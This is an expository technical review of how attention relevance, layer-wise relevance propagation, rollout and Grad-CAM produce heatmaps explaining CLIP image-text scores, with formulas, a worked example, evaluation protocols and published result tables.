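# Relevance propagation and head-wise decomposition of CLIP image-text scores

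## The CLIP score and what a heatmap of it claims

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and engineers have since used it to build image classifiers, segmentation tools and image generators. The network turns the image into one vector and the text into another, and the CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two. The score does not show which part of the image produced it, so researchers have devised ways to trace it back through the network and draw the result over the image as a heatmap.

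Two of these methods use the image encoder's internals. Attention relevance, which Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published in 2021, weights the encoder's attention maps by their gradients and accumulates them over layers. Embedding decomposition, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt proposed in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), splits the image vector exactly into contributions from layers, attention heads and patches. Both are alternatives to Grad-CAM, an older and simpler technique. Comparing the three requires knowing how CLIP computes its score and deciding what makes a heatmap of that score correct.

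### Two encoders and one number

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, so that an image $I$ and a text $t$ become vectors of the same length, their embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

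Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and scored every image against every text, about a billion combinations. The loss measures how well these scores match each image to its own text among the 32,768, and each text to its own image. A learned temperature scales the scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Training thus raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers the rest. Nothing in the procedure indicates where objects are in an image, so any ability CLIP has to localize them is a by-product.

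CLIP's two encoders exchange no information before the final comparison, so CLIP has no attention weights that link words to image patches. Some other vision-language models do have such weights, and they would be the obvious place to look for a heatmap. For a fixed text, the text encoder gives one fixed direction in the shared space, and the remaining task is to explain how the image embedding came to point that way.

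Radford and colleagues used CLIP as a classifier without further training ("zero-shot"). They put each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encoded the resulting sentences, and assigned each image to the class with the highest score. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The classification depends only on how the scores rank, so an image region that raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount would affect every score but not the classification.

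### Inside the image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional image encoders and three vision transformers. Embedding decomposition relies on the structure of the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced for image classification in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020).

The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch.

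The tokens then pass through $L$ layers, 12 in ViT-B/16 and 24 in the larger ViT-L/14. Each layer consists of an attention step (MSA, for multi-head self-attention) and a small feed-forward network (MLP). If $Z^{l}$ holds all the tokens after layer $l$, then

$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})\big)+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\hat Z^{l})\big)+\hat Z^{l}$$

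Each of the two steps adds its output to the existing tokens, and this running sum is called the residual stream. LN stands for layer normalization, which subtracts from each token the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because the divisor depends on the token, the operation is not linear, which complicates splitting the final vector into a sum.

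The attention step runs several heads in parallel, 12 of them in ViT-B/16. Within a head, learned linear maps give every token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head's output for the class token is a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches, $i=0$ is the class token, and $D_h$ is the length of the head's vectors (64 in this model). The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes each patch token's output in the same way, using that token's own query. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, applies one more linear map and adds the result to the residual stream.

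The MLP processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. After a few layers, a patch token may hold much information from elsewhere in the image, but a heatmap still draws the token's relevance at its original square. All the methods compared here assume that the relevance belongs there.

After the last layer, CLIP takes the class token alone, normalizes it and multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$:

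$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,\mathrm{LN}(z^{L}_{0})$$

The final states of the patch tokens do not appear in this formula, so the gradient of the score with respect to them is exactly zero. Patches affect the score only through attention. The last attention step computes its keys and values from the previous layer's patch tokens, so those are the last patch states that can affect the score. Not all vision transformers work this way. SigLIP, a related model, pools its last-layer patch tokens with an extra attention step, so their final states do affect its score.

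One can compare the final patch tokens with the text embedding and present the similarities as a heatmap, but such maps often give higher scores to the background than to the object. This puzzle has prompted much of the interest in better methods.

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, whose layers produce one grid of activations per feature channel. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to every activation and averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels at each grid position and sets negative sums to zero, so that only evidence in favour remains. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, where the features are most abstract but still lie on a grid that matches the image.

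In a vision transformer the patch tokens form the grid, and their $d$ coordinates can serve as channels. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, a paper that presents a rival heatmap method, give the adapted formula for layer $l$:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z^{l}_{i,k}},\qquad E_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_k\,z^{l}_{i,k}\right)\quad (i\ge 1)$$

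The values $E_i$, enlarged to the size of the image, are the heatmap.

The advice to take the last layer fails here. If the average runs over the patch tokens only, every gradient in it is zero and the map is blank. If it includes the class token, as in the formula above, the weights are no longer zero, but they multiply patch vectors that play no part in the score, so the map would show resemblance rather than influence on the score. Grad-CAM therefore needs an earlier layer, and there is no principled rule for choosing which one. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the penultimate layer. Bousselham and colleagues chose layer 8 of 12 for ViT-B/16 by trial, and included the class token because that gave slightly better results. Figures for "Grad-CAM" on CLIP from two different papers may therefore describe rather different maps.

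Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions is a second weak point. In a convolutional network that ends by averaging each channel over the grid and applying a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's average loses nothing. In CLIP, the class token draws on the patches with unequal attention weights, so the gradients differ from patch to patch and the average discards those differences. Zhao and colleagues found Grad-CAM's maps of CLIP noisy, and suspect that the layer features of vision transformers are unsuited to this family of methods.

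### Where the object is and what the score depends on

Suppose the text is "a photo of a waterbird" and the image shows a duck on a lake. A heatmap could be right in the sense that it covers the duck, or in the sense that it covers whatever raised the score, which might be the duck, the lake or some of each. In Waterbirds, a dataset Gandelsman and colleagues use that combines photographs of birds with land and water backgrounds, models tend to misclassify waterbirds that appear on land. If a model relies on the water, a heatmap that highlights the lake explains the score well but outlines the bird poorly.

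A heatmap localizes well if it matches the position of the named object, and it is faithful if it matches what the model's score depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated the two separately. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of an image, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation averaged 0.254 over 2,510 images, which was better than the alternatives they tried but still far from close agreement. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko argued in *RISE* (2018) that localization tests cannot establish whether a heatmap shows the true cause of a model's decision, because the people who drew the reference regions knew nothing about the model.

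A localization score can still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if there is independent reason to think the model relies on the object. Such reliance is often plausible for ordinary photographs, but it is still an assumption, and the heatmap was meant to reveal which regions the model relies on.

### How researchers test each claim

| Test | What it measures | Procedure | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
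| Pixel accuracy | Localization | Cut the map at a threshold into object and background; take the share of pixels that match a hand-drawn mask | Higher |
| mIoU (mean intersection over union) | Localization | Cut the map at a threshold; divide the area shared with the mask by the area covered by either; average | Higher |
| mAP (mean average precision) | Localization | Combine precision and recall over all thresholds; average over images | Higher |
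| Pointing game | Localization | Count a hit if the map's highest point lies on the object; take the share of hits | Higher |
| Positive removal | Faithfulness | Mask the most relevant pixels first; take the area under the accuracy curve | Lower |
| Negative removal | Faithfulness | Mask the least relevant pixels first; take the area under the accuracy curve | Higher |
| Deletion | Faithfulness | Remove the most relevant pixels first; take the area under the curve of class probability or accuracy | Lower |
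| Insertion | Faithfulness | Start from a blank or blurred image and add the most relevant pixels first; take the area under the same kind of curve | Higher |

The segmentation tests need images with object masks. Gandelsman and colleagues used the 4,276 images of ImageNet-Segmentation, while Zhao and colleagues used the similarly named ImageNet-S, with 12,419. Chefer, Gur and Wolf thresholded each map at its mean value in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), and Bousselham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so the same map can get different pixel accuracy and mIoU in the two set-ups. The threshold doesn't affect mAP, which depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. If the object fills a fifth of the image, an empty map scores 80% on pixel accuracy but zero on mIoU computed on the object. The pointing game uses only one pixel of the map, so Zhao and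 colleagues add a variant that measures the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the mask.

Removal tests need a classifier and labels but no masks. In the usual protocol, which the replication study *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) follows, the experimenter removes 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10% and records the model's accuracy at each step. If the map is faithful, accuracy drops sharply in the early steps under positive removal and stays high for many steps under negative removal. The experimenter can draw the map for either the predicted class or the correct class, and papers often report both.

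*RISE* introduced deletion and insertion, which are similar to these tests. Deletion removes pixels in the same order as positive removal. Insertion is negative removal run backwards, provided both use the same filler for missing pixels, because an image with the top 10% of pixels inserted is the same as one with the bottom 90% masked. The tests differ in range and step size. Zhao and colleagues change 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, so they stop at half the image. They also subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, for which higher is better. Areas from different protocols are not comparable, even for the same model and heatmaps.

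In all four removal tests, a half-masked photograph is unlike anything in the model's training data, so accuracy may fall because evidence is gone or because the image looks strange. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason, since it starts close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. It also reports that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, so a method can lead on one test and trail on the other without any error in the experiment.

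The heatmap also explains only one CLIP score, while the test records accuracy, which depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other classes. Masking a region that supports a competing class can therefore raise accuracy. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes an image that contains a zebra when the target is a different class. Attention relevance gives the zebra and the background some positive relevance. If that relevance is lower than the target's, positive removal still masks the target first and does not reveal the mistake. Negative removal does reveal it, because a map that ranks the zebra lowest has it masked at the start, and the model then classifies the rest of the image more easily.

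## How relevance is propagated through attention layers

Attention relevance combines two older techniques. It chains the attention maps of successive layers, as attention rollout does, and aims to trace one particular output back to the input, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced this combination in 2020 and simplified it in 2021. They developed both versions on image classifiers, text classifiers, question-answering models and an object detector, so the score $y$ in their formulas is the model's output for one class or answer.

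### Attention rollout

An attention map is a square table of weights in which row $i$ shows how strongly token $i$ attends to each token. By the last layer, the patch tokens have mixed, so a heatmap of the class token's row does not show where in the input the information came from. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens of language models.

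Rollout treats each layer as a linear mixing of tokens. It leaves out the value maps and the MLP, and averages the attention weights over heads to get one map $W^l$ per layer. The residual stream adds each token's old state to what the token reads, so the layer multiplies the tokens by $W^l+I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving this makes every row sum to one again:

$$A^l=0.5\,W^l+0.5\,I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^1$$

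Each entry of the matrix product sums the weights of all paths from an input token to a final token, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out the words one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the class token's raw attention had a mean rank correlation of 0.29 with these measurements, and rollout had 0.71. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advised caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

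Rollout's most serious fault is that it relies on attention weights, which are never negative. They measure how strongly one token attends to another, but the effect on the score also depends on the content of the attended token. Suppose one head attends to a patch with weight 0.3 and the patch's value vector lowers the class score. Rollout treats the patch as if it had raised the score. If a second head attends to the same patch with the same weight and raises the score by an equal amount, the two effects cancel, but rollout still assigns the patch the average weight of 0.3. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* points out that rollout also ignores the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

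### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works backwards from the output, and it does keep track of signs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the prediction $f(x)$. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

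$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The fractions of relevance a neuron passes to its inputs sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to $f(x)$. This property is called conservation. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

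Conservation alone does not make a relevance map meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can be evidence against the predicted class.

Transformers cause two further difficulties. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. If the proportional rule passes relevance to both factors of a product, each factor receives the full amount and the total doubles. Residual connections add two vectors, and the rule preserves the total relevance there, but the two shares can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so if the sum has relevance 2, they receive 60 and −58.

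Elena Voita and colleagues had used LRP in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to find which heads mattered in a translation model, stopping the propagation at the layer of interest, before it reached the input. Heads differed greatly in importance, which is a reason not to average them equally as rollout does. Chefer, Gur and Wolf later turned this technique into a heatmap baseline, "partial LRP", by using the relevances in the last attention layer to average its heads.

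### The hybrid method of 2020

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf address both difficulties by rescaling relevance. When the network adds or multiplies two tensors, the method computes relevance for each, then rescales both so that their totals add up to the incoming relevance. Each tensor's share is proportional to the absolute value of its summed relevance before rescaling. The method applies LRP from the class score back through the network, giving each attention map $A^l$ a relevance map $R_A^l$ of the same shape.

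The heatmap doesn't come from following LRP down to the pixels. Instead, the method multiplies each relevance map by the gradient of the score with respect to the attention map, and chains the layers as rollout does:

$$\bar A^l=\mathbb E_h\!\left[\big(\nabla A^l\odot R_A^l\big)^+\right],\qquad C=(I+\bar A^L)\cdots(I+\bar A^1)$$

Here $\nabla A^l=\partial y/\partial A^l$, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, the superscript $+$ sets negative entries to zero, and $\mathbb E_h$ averages over heads. The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, without the class token's own entry. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), which Chefer and Wolf co-wrote, calls this a hybrid of LRP scores and attention maps. Conservation holds during the LRP pass but not in the finished map, because the gradients, the removal of negative entries and the chaining all change the total.

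The hybrid did far better than plain LRP in removal tests on ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. When LRP was carried through to the input, the area under the accuracy curve was 43.49% for negative removal and 41.94% for positive removal. Accuracy fell about equally fast whichever end of the ranking was removed first, so the ranking held little information. The hybrid scored 54.16% and 17.03%. A variant that used only the last attention layer reached 52.43% and 18.01%, so chaining the layers explains only a small part of the improvement on this model.

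### The generic rule of 2021

The hybrid method had no rule for cross-attention, in which the tokens of one modality read those of another, and LRP requires a custom implementation of every layer in the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed both limitations. They replaced the LRP relevance of each attention map with the map itself:

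$$\bar A=\mathbb E_h\!\left[\big(\nabla A\odot A\big)^+\right]$$

The calculation needs one forward pass to record the attention maps and one backward pass to get their gradients. The gradient supplies the sign that rollout lacks. In a single head, the weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies the value vector $v_j$ on its way into the output $o_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}=v_j\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

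The gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is positive if the information passed from token $j$ to token $i$ raises the score, and negative if it lowers it. Multiplying this gradient by $A_{ij}$ gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop if the weight were zero. The gradients, and therefore the relevance map, depend on the class being scored.

The rule removes negative entries before it averages the heads, so opposing heads still cannot cancel. In the earlier example, a patch raises the class score through one head and lowers it equally through another. The rule replaces the opposing head's contribution with zero before averaging, so the patch keeps half the supporting head's credit although its net effect is zero. A patch that only lowers the score gets no credit and looks the same on the map as a patch that has no effect.

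The layers then accumulate in a relevance matrix $R$, whose entry $R_{ij}$ records how much input token $j$ has contributed to token $i$ so far. Before the first layer each token contains only itself, so $R$ starts as the identity matrix. Every self-attention layer, from first to last, updates it:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The term $\bar A R$ gives each token a share of the accumulated relevance of the tokens it attends to. The term $R$ represents the residual stream. Over all layers, the rule gives $(I+\bar A^L)\cdots(I+\bar A^1)$, the same product as in the hybrid method. The class token's row again provides the heatmap.

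### A two-layer example

Consider a network with two layers, a class token CLS and two patches, A and B. Suppose the gradient-weighted maps, with rows and columns in the order CLS, A, B, are

$$\bar A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&0.1\\0&0&0.5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&0.1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 1, the class token attends weakly to both patches, and patch A attends strongly to patch B. In layer 2, only the class token's row has non-zero entries, because the final patch states do not affect the score.

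After layer 1 the relevance matrix is

$$R^1=I+\bar A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1&0.1\\0&1&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2 the class token takes 0.4 of A's row and 0.1 of B's row, and adds them to its own:

$$(1,\,0.1,\,0.1)+0.4\,(0,\,1,\,0.5)+0.1\,(0,\,0,\,1)=(1,\,0.5,\,0.4)$$

The heatmap therefore shows 0.5 at A and 0.4 at B, whereas the last layer alone would have given 0.4 and 0.1. Of B's 0.4, 0.2 comes from the class token's direct attention to B (0.1 in each layer), and 0.2 comes through A, which had already taken in information from B.

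The example also shows why the update must keep the old $R$. The update $R\leftarrow\bar A R$ would count only paths that move to another token in every layer. The class token's row would then be $(0, 0, 0.2)$, which assigns zero relevance to patch A even though it has the largest direct influence.

### Cross-attention

Models with separate text and image streams need one relevance matrix for each pairing of modalities. If $q$ denotes the tokens that read and $k$ the tokens they read from, $R^{qq}$ and $R^{kk}$ start as identity matrices, while $R^{qk}$ and $R^{kq}$ start at zero because neither modality has yet seen the other. Self-attention layers update $R^{qq}$ as before and apply the same rule to $R^{qk}$. A cross-attention layer makes two updates:

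$$R^{qk}\leftarrow R^{qk}+(\bar R^{qq})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{kk},\qquad R^{qq}\leftarrow R^{qq}+\bar A R^{kq}$$

The bar over $R^{qq}$ and $R^{kk}$ denotes row normalization, which subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the accumulated part small, so without normalization the identity would outweigh it. Normalization gives equal weight to a token's own content and to the content mixed in from other tokens. CLIP's two encoders use only self-attention, so for them the method reduces to $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$.

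### Results on models other than CLIP

Chefer and colleagues ran removal tests on two models that answer questions about images. LXMERT has separate text and image streams joined by cross-attention, while VisualBERT puts words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention. They removed image tokens and words in separate tests, using 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a visual question-answering dataset. They also repeated the ImageNet test on ViT-Base, with maps for the predicted class. The table lists areas under the accuracy curve in percent, where higher is better for negative removal and lower is better for positive removal.

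| Test | Attention relevance | Hybrid (2020) | Partial LRP | Raw attention | Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image, negative | 63.24 | 61.46 | 60.90 | 61.34 | 58.64 | 60.08 |
| LXMERT, image, positive | 51.10 | 52.75 | 52.82 | 54.17 | 57.23 | 59.21 |
| LXMERT, text, negative | 48.70 | 48.24 | 45.15 | 38.32 | 32.05 | 37.99 |
| LXMERT, text, positive | 21.61 | 21.68 | 24.22 | 32.56 | 39.29 | 34.14 |
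| VisualBERT, image, negative | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.42 | 67.68 | 67.44 | 65.89 |
| VisualBERT, image, positive | 49.90 | 49.39 | 51.22 | 50.85 | 58.41 | 63.00 |
| VisualBERT, text, negative | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.51 | 46.99 | 40.93 | 44.31 |
| VisualBERT, text, positive | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.85 | 36.52 | 40.77 | 41.45 |
| ViT-Base, negative | 54.61 | 54.16 | 50.49 | 45.55 | 53.10 | 41.52 |
| ViT-Base, positive | 17.32 | 17.03 | 19.64 | 23.99 | 20.05 | 34.06 |

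Attention relevance performs best in eight of the ten tests, and the hybrid in the other two. The differences are small in the image tests on the question-answering models, partly because those models can often answer correctly from the question alone, so their accuracy stays well above zero even without an image.

Grad-CAM performs worse than attention relevance in every comparison, with the largest gap on ViT-Base. This version of Grad-CAM treats the heads of the last attention layer as its channels, while another version uses the coordinates of patch tokens. It probably does poorly because it averages gradients over positions, whereas the Chefer methods multiply each attention entry by its own gradient. The choice of layer does not explain the result, since the hybrid restricted to the same layer did almost as well as the full hybrid.

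The largest gap between the methods appeared on DETR, an object detector whose query vectors draw information from the encoded image through cross-attention. Each query stands for one possible object, and its row of the relevance matrix serves as that object's heatmap. DETR had been trained only on bounding boxes. Chefer and colleagues converted the heatmaps into masks and compared them with the hand-drawn masks for the 5,000 validation images in MSCOCO, a standard detection dataset. Average precision (AP) was 13.1 for attention relevance, 7.2 for the hybrid, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout.

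These scores measure localization under lenient conditions. A mask counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true mask was at least 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, and small objects were left out. With a stricter threshold, attention relevance scored only two to three times chance, and the other methods barely beat chance. The comparison also favours the newer method because the hybrid had no rule for cross-attention and used only the last cross-attention map. Ablations on DETR show that accumulation is essential there, since AP fell to 0.1 without it. Removing row normalization reduced AP to 11.7.

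### Relevance without conservation

On ViT-Base, the 2021 method differs from the hybrid only in using $A$ where the hybrid uses $R_A$. Their results are almost equal, with the 2021 method ahead by 0.45 points on negative removal and the hybrid ahead by 0.29 on positive removal. Putting LRP back into the 2021 method for LXMERT also made little difference. Negative removal of image tokens fell from 63.24% to 62.41%, and positive removal stayed at 51.10%. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary, and the gradients and attention maps evidently accounted for most of the hybrid's performance.

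Dropping LRP also removed the conservation rule, although the name "relevance" stayed. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) still classes both methods as relevance propagation. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) uses conservation to distinguish a true decomposition of the prediction from a heuristic saliency map. By that standard, attention relevance is a heuristic. The values 0.5 and 0.4 in the two-layer example are not shares of any score, and the propagation rule does not require them to add up to one.

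Even the ratio of two patches' relevances depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the network's output leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but doubles all gradients, and therefore all entries of $\bar A^1$ and $\bar A^2$. The contribution of a one-step path then doubles, but that of a two-step path quadruples because it contains two gradients. Patch A rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and patch B from 0.4 to 1.2, so B overtakes A. Under LRP's proportional rule, every relevance would double. CLIP's scores are multiplied by a temperature during training, so the relevance map can depend on whether the gradient is computed from the scores before or after this multiplication.

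It is less clear that conservation makes a map more faithful. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on a sentiment classifier and found that neither attention relevance nor rollout conserves the output. They proposed an LRP variant that nearly conserves it. The variant treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during propagation, which makes both operations linear. The divisor matters because scaling the input of a normalization layer barely changes its output, so if relevance is gradient times input, its sum shrinks almost to zero at each such layer.

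Ali and colleagues then added words or image segments in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Their variant scored higher than attention relevance on all nine datasets, including 0.908 versus 0.821 on movie-review sentences. On handwritten digits cut into segments, it scored 0.948, compared with 0.426 for attention relevance and 0.324 for a random order. Plain gradient times input scored 0.942 on the same digits, even though its relevance totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, so a map can apparently rank regions well without conserving relevance. The tests covered only text and graph transformers, so they do not show how the methods compare on a vision transformer like CLIP's.

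Later work has mostly tried to improve the backward pass. AttnLRP, a 2024 method, also passes relevance through the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's rules amount to gradient times input on a network with modified non-linear layers. Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP as their baseline and add rules for the position vectors, whose share of the relevance earlier methods had discarded. They report better results than AttnLRP on both text and images. *LibraGrad* (2024) corrects the flow of gradients through the network and then applies FullGrad+, a method that is not specific to transformers. With that correction, FullGrad+ outperformed the 2021 attention method on most metrics and models.

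## Attention relevance applied to CLIP's separate encoders

Chefer and colleagues mention CLIP in the introduction to their 2021 paper but report no experiment on it. They demonstrated the method on CLIP in the paper's code repository. The repository's description, as copied in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue (*transformer-mm-explainability*), lists a separate CLIP notebook and an online demo that Paul Hilders, Danilo de Goede and Piyush Bagad built for a course at the University of Amsterdam. The demo's Hugging Face page calls the method "Gradient-weighted Attention Rollout" and includes a warning that it only estimates the model's real behaviour. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) later gave the formulas for CLIP and used the maps to improve text prompts and guide image generators.

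### One score, two maps

Because CLIP has no cross-attention, each encoder gets its own relevance matrix, and the text can affect the image map only through the gradient of the score. If $e_I$ and $e_t$ are the image and text embeddings scaled to length one, then

$$s=e_I\cdot e_t,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{\text{image}}_{jk}}=e_t\cdot\frac{\partial e_I}{\partial A^{\text{image}}_{jk}},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{\text{text}}_{jk}}=e_I\cdot\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial A^{\text{text}}_{jk}}$$

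For a given image, the image encoder's attention weights and the derivative of $e_I$ are the same for every text. Changing the text only changes $e_t$, the direction onto which the formula projects that derivative. Whatever the embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" have in common adds the same amount to both gradients, so similar prompts tend to produce similar maps. Likewise, the image affects the word map only through $e_I$.

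The two maps don't show which word matched which region. For "a dog beside a cat", they may highlight both animals in the image and both nouns in the text without linking each noun to its animal. Other methods attribute the score to pairs of inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) does this for CLIP. BiLRP, which *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes, runs LRP separately for every embedding dimension of both encoders and multiplies the two resulting matrices. This gives one value for each pair of inputs but requires many backward passes instead of one.

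### The procedure and its default setting

Towhee (2022), an open-source library, includes a version of the authors' CLIP code. It works as follows:

1. Encode the image and the text and compute their score.
2. Take the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights of each layer, from a chosen start layer to the last.
3. Combine the gradients and attention weights of each layer into $\bar A$ and update the encoder's relevance matrix by the 2021 rule.
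4. For the image, read the class token's row without its own entry, arrange the values on the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. For the text, read the row of the end-of-text token, whose final state becomes the text embedding, and keep only the entries for the words.

The default start layer is 11 for both encoders. The code counts from zero, so in a 12-layer encoder such as ViT-B/16 this is the last layer, and the loop skips the other eleven. The relevance matrix is then $I+\bar A^{12}$, and the heatmap is the class token's row of $\bar A^{12}$, with no propagation across layers. In the earlier two-layer example, using only the last layer would miss what patch B contributes through patch A.

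On the 24-layer ViT-L/14, however, the same default accumulates the last 13 layers. Paiss and colleagues describe the update for CLIP's attention layers without restricting it to the last one. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models for surgery, also updates the matrix recursively through the layers, but labels the final heatmap "Grad-CAM-ViT". Readers comparing published maps therefore have to check the start layer as well as the method's name.

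The start layer also determines whether CLIP's temperature matters. Towhee's code differentiates the model's output after the temperature has scaled it by a factor that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. This scaling does not change the ranking of patches if relevance comes only from the last layer, but it gives indirect paths more weight if relevance accumulates across layers.

### What the word map has been good for

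Paiss and colleagues define a word's relevance as the highest relevance among its tokens. In matching image-caption pairs from the MSCOCO validation set, nouns had much higher average relevance than prepositions or adjectives. They concluded that CLIP's score depends more on which objects are present than on their attributes or positions.

Paiss and colleagues also used the word map to train prompts. Existing methods learn the words around a class name from a few labelled images, but the learned prompt can match an image for reasons unrelated to the class name. They added a loss term that increases the relevance of the correct class name and decreases that of wrong ones. With one training image per class and the class name at the end of the prompt, ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/16 rose from 63.63% to 66.19%. The word map evidently contains useful information about the score, though this experiment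 does not test the image map.

Word maps have the same positional problem as image maps. CLIP's text encoder lets each token attend to the tokens before it, so by the last layer the token for "muffin" in "strawberry muffin" may also contain information about the strawberry. A map from the last layer alone would attribute all the information in that token to "muffin".

### Faults of the image map

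Early studies found that transformer heatmaps worked poorly on CLIP. *gScoreCAM* (2022) reported that existing methods either did not apply to CLIP's vision transformers or performed badly on them, and used its convolutional encoders instead. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found that several explanation methods highlighted backgrounds and produced scattered noise on both convolutional and transformer encoders, so some of these problems are not specific to attention relevance.

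One fault in attention relevance comes from the attention weights. Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention concentrates on a few spots, often in the background, and that attention relevance shows similar artifacts. In their example for the prompt "basket", the basket is only faintly visible among the noise.

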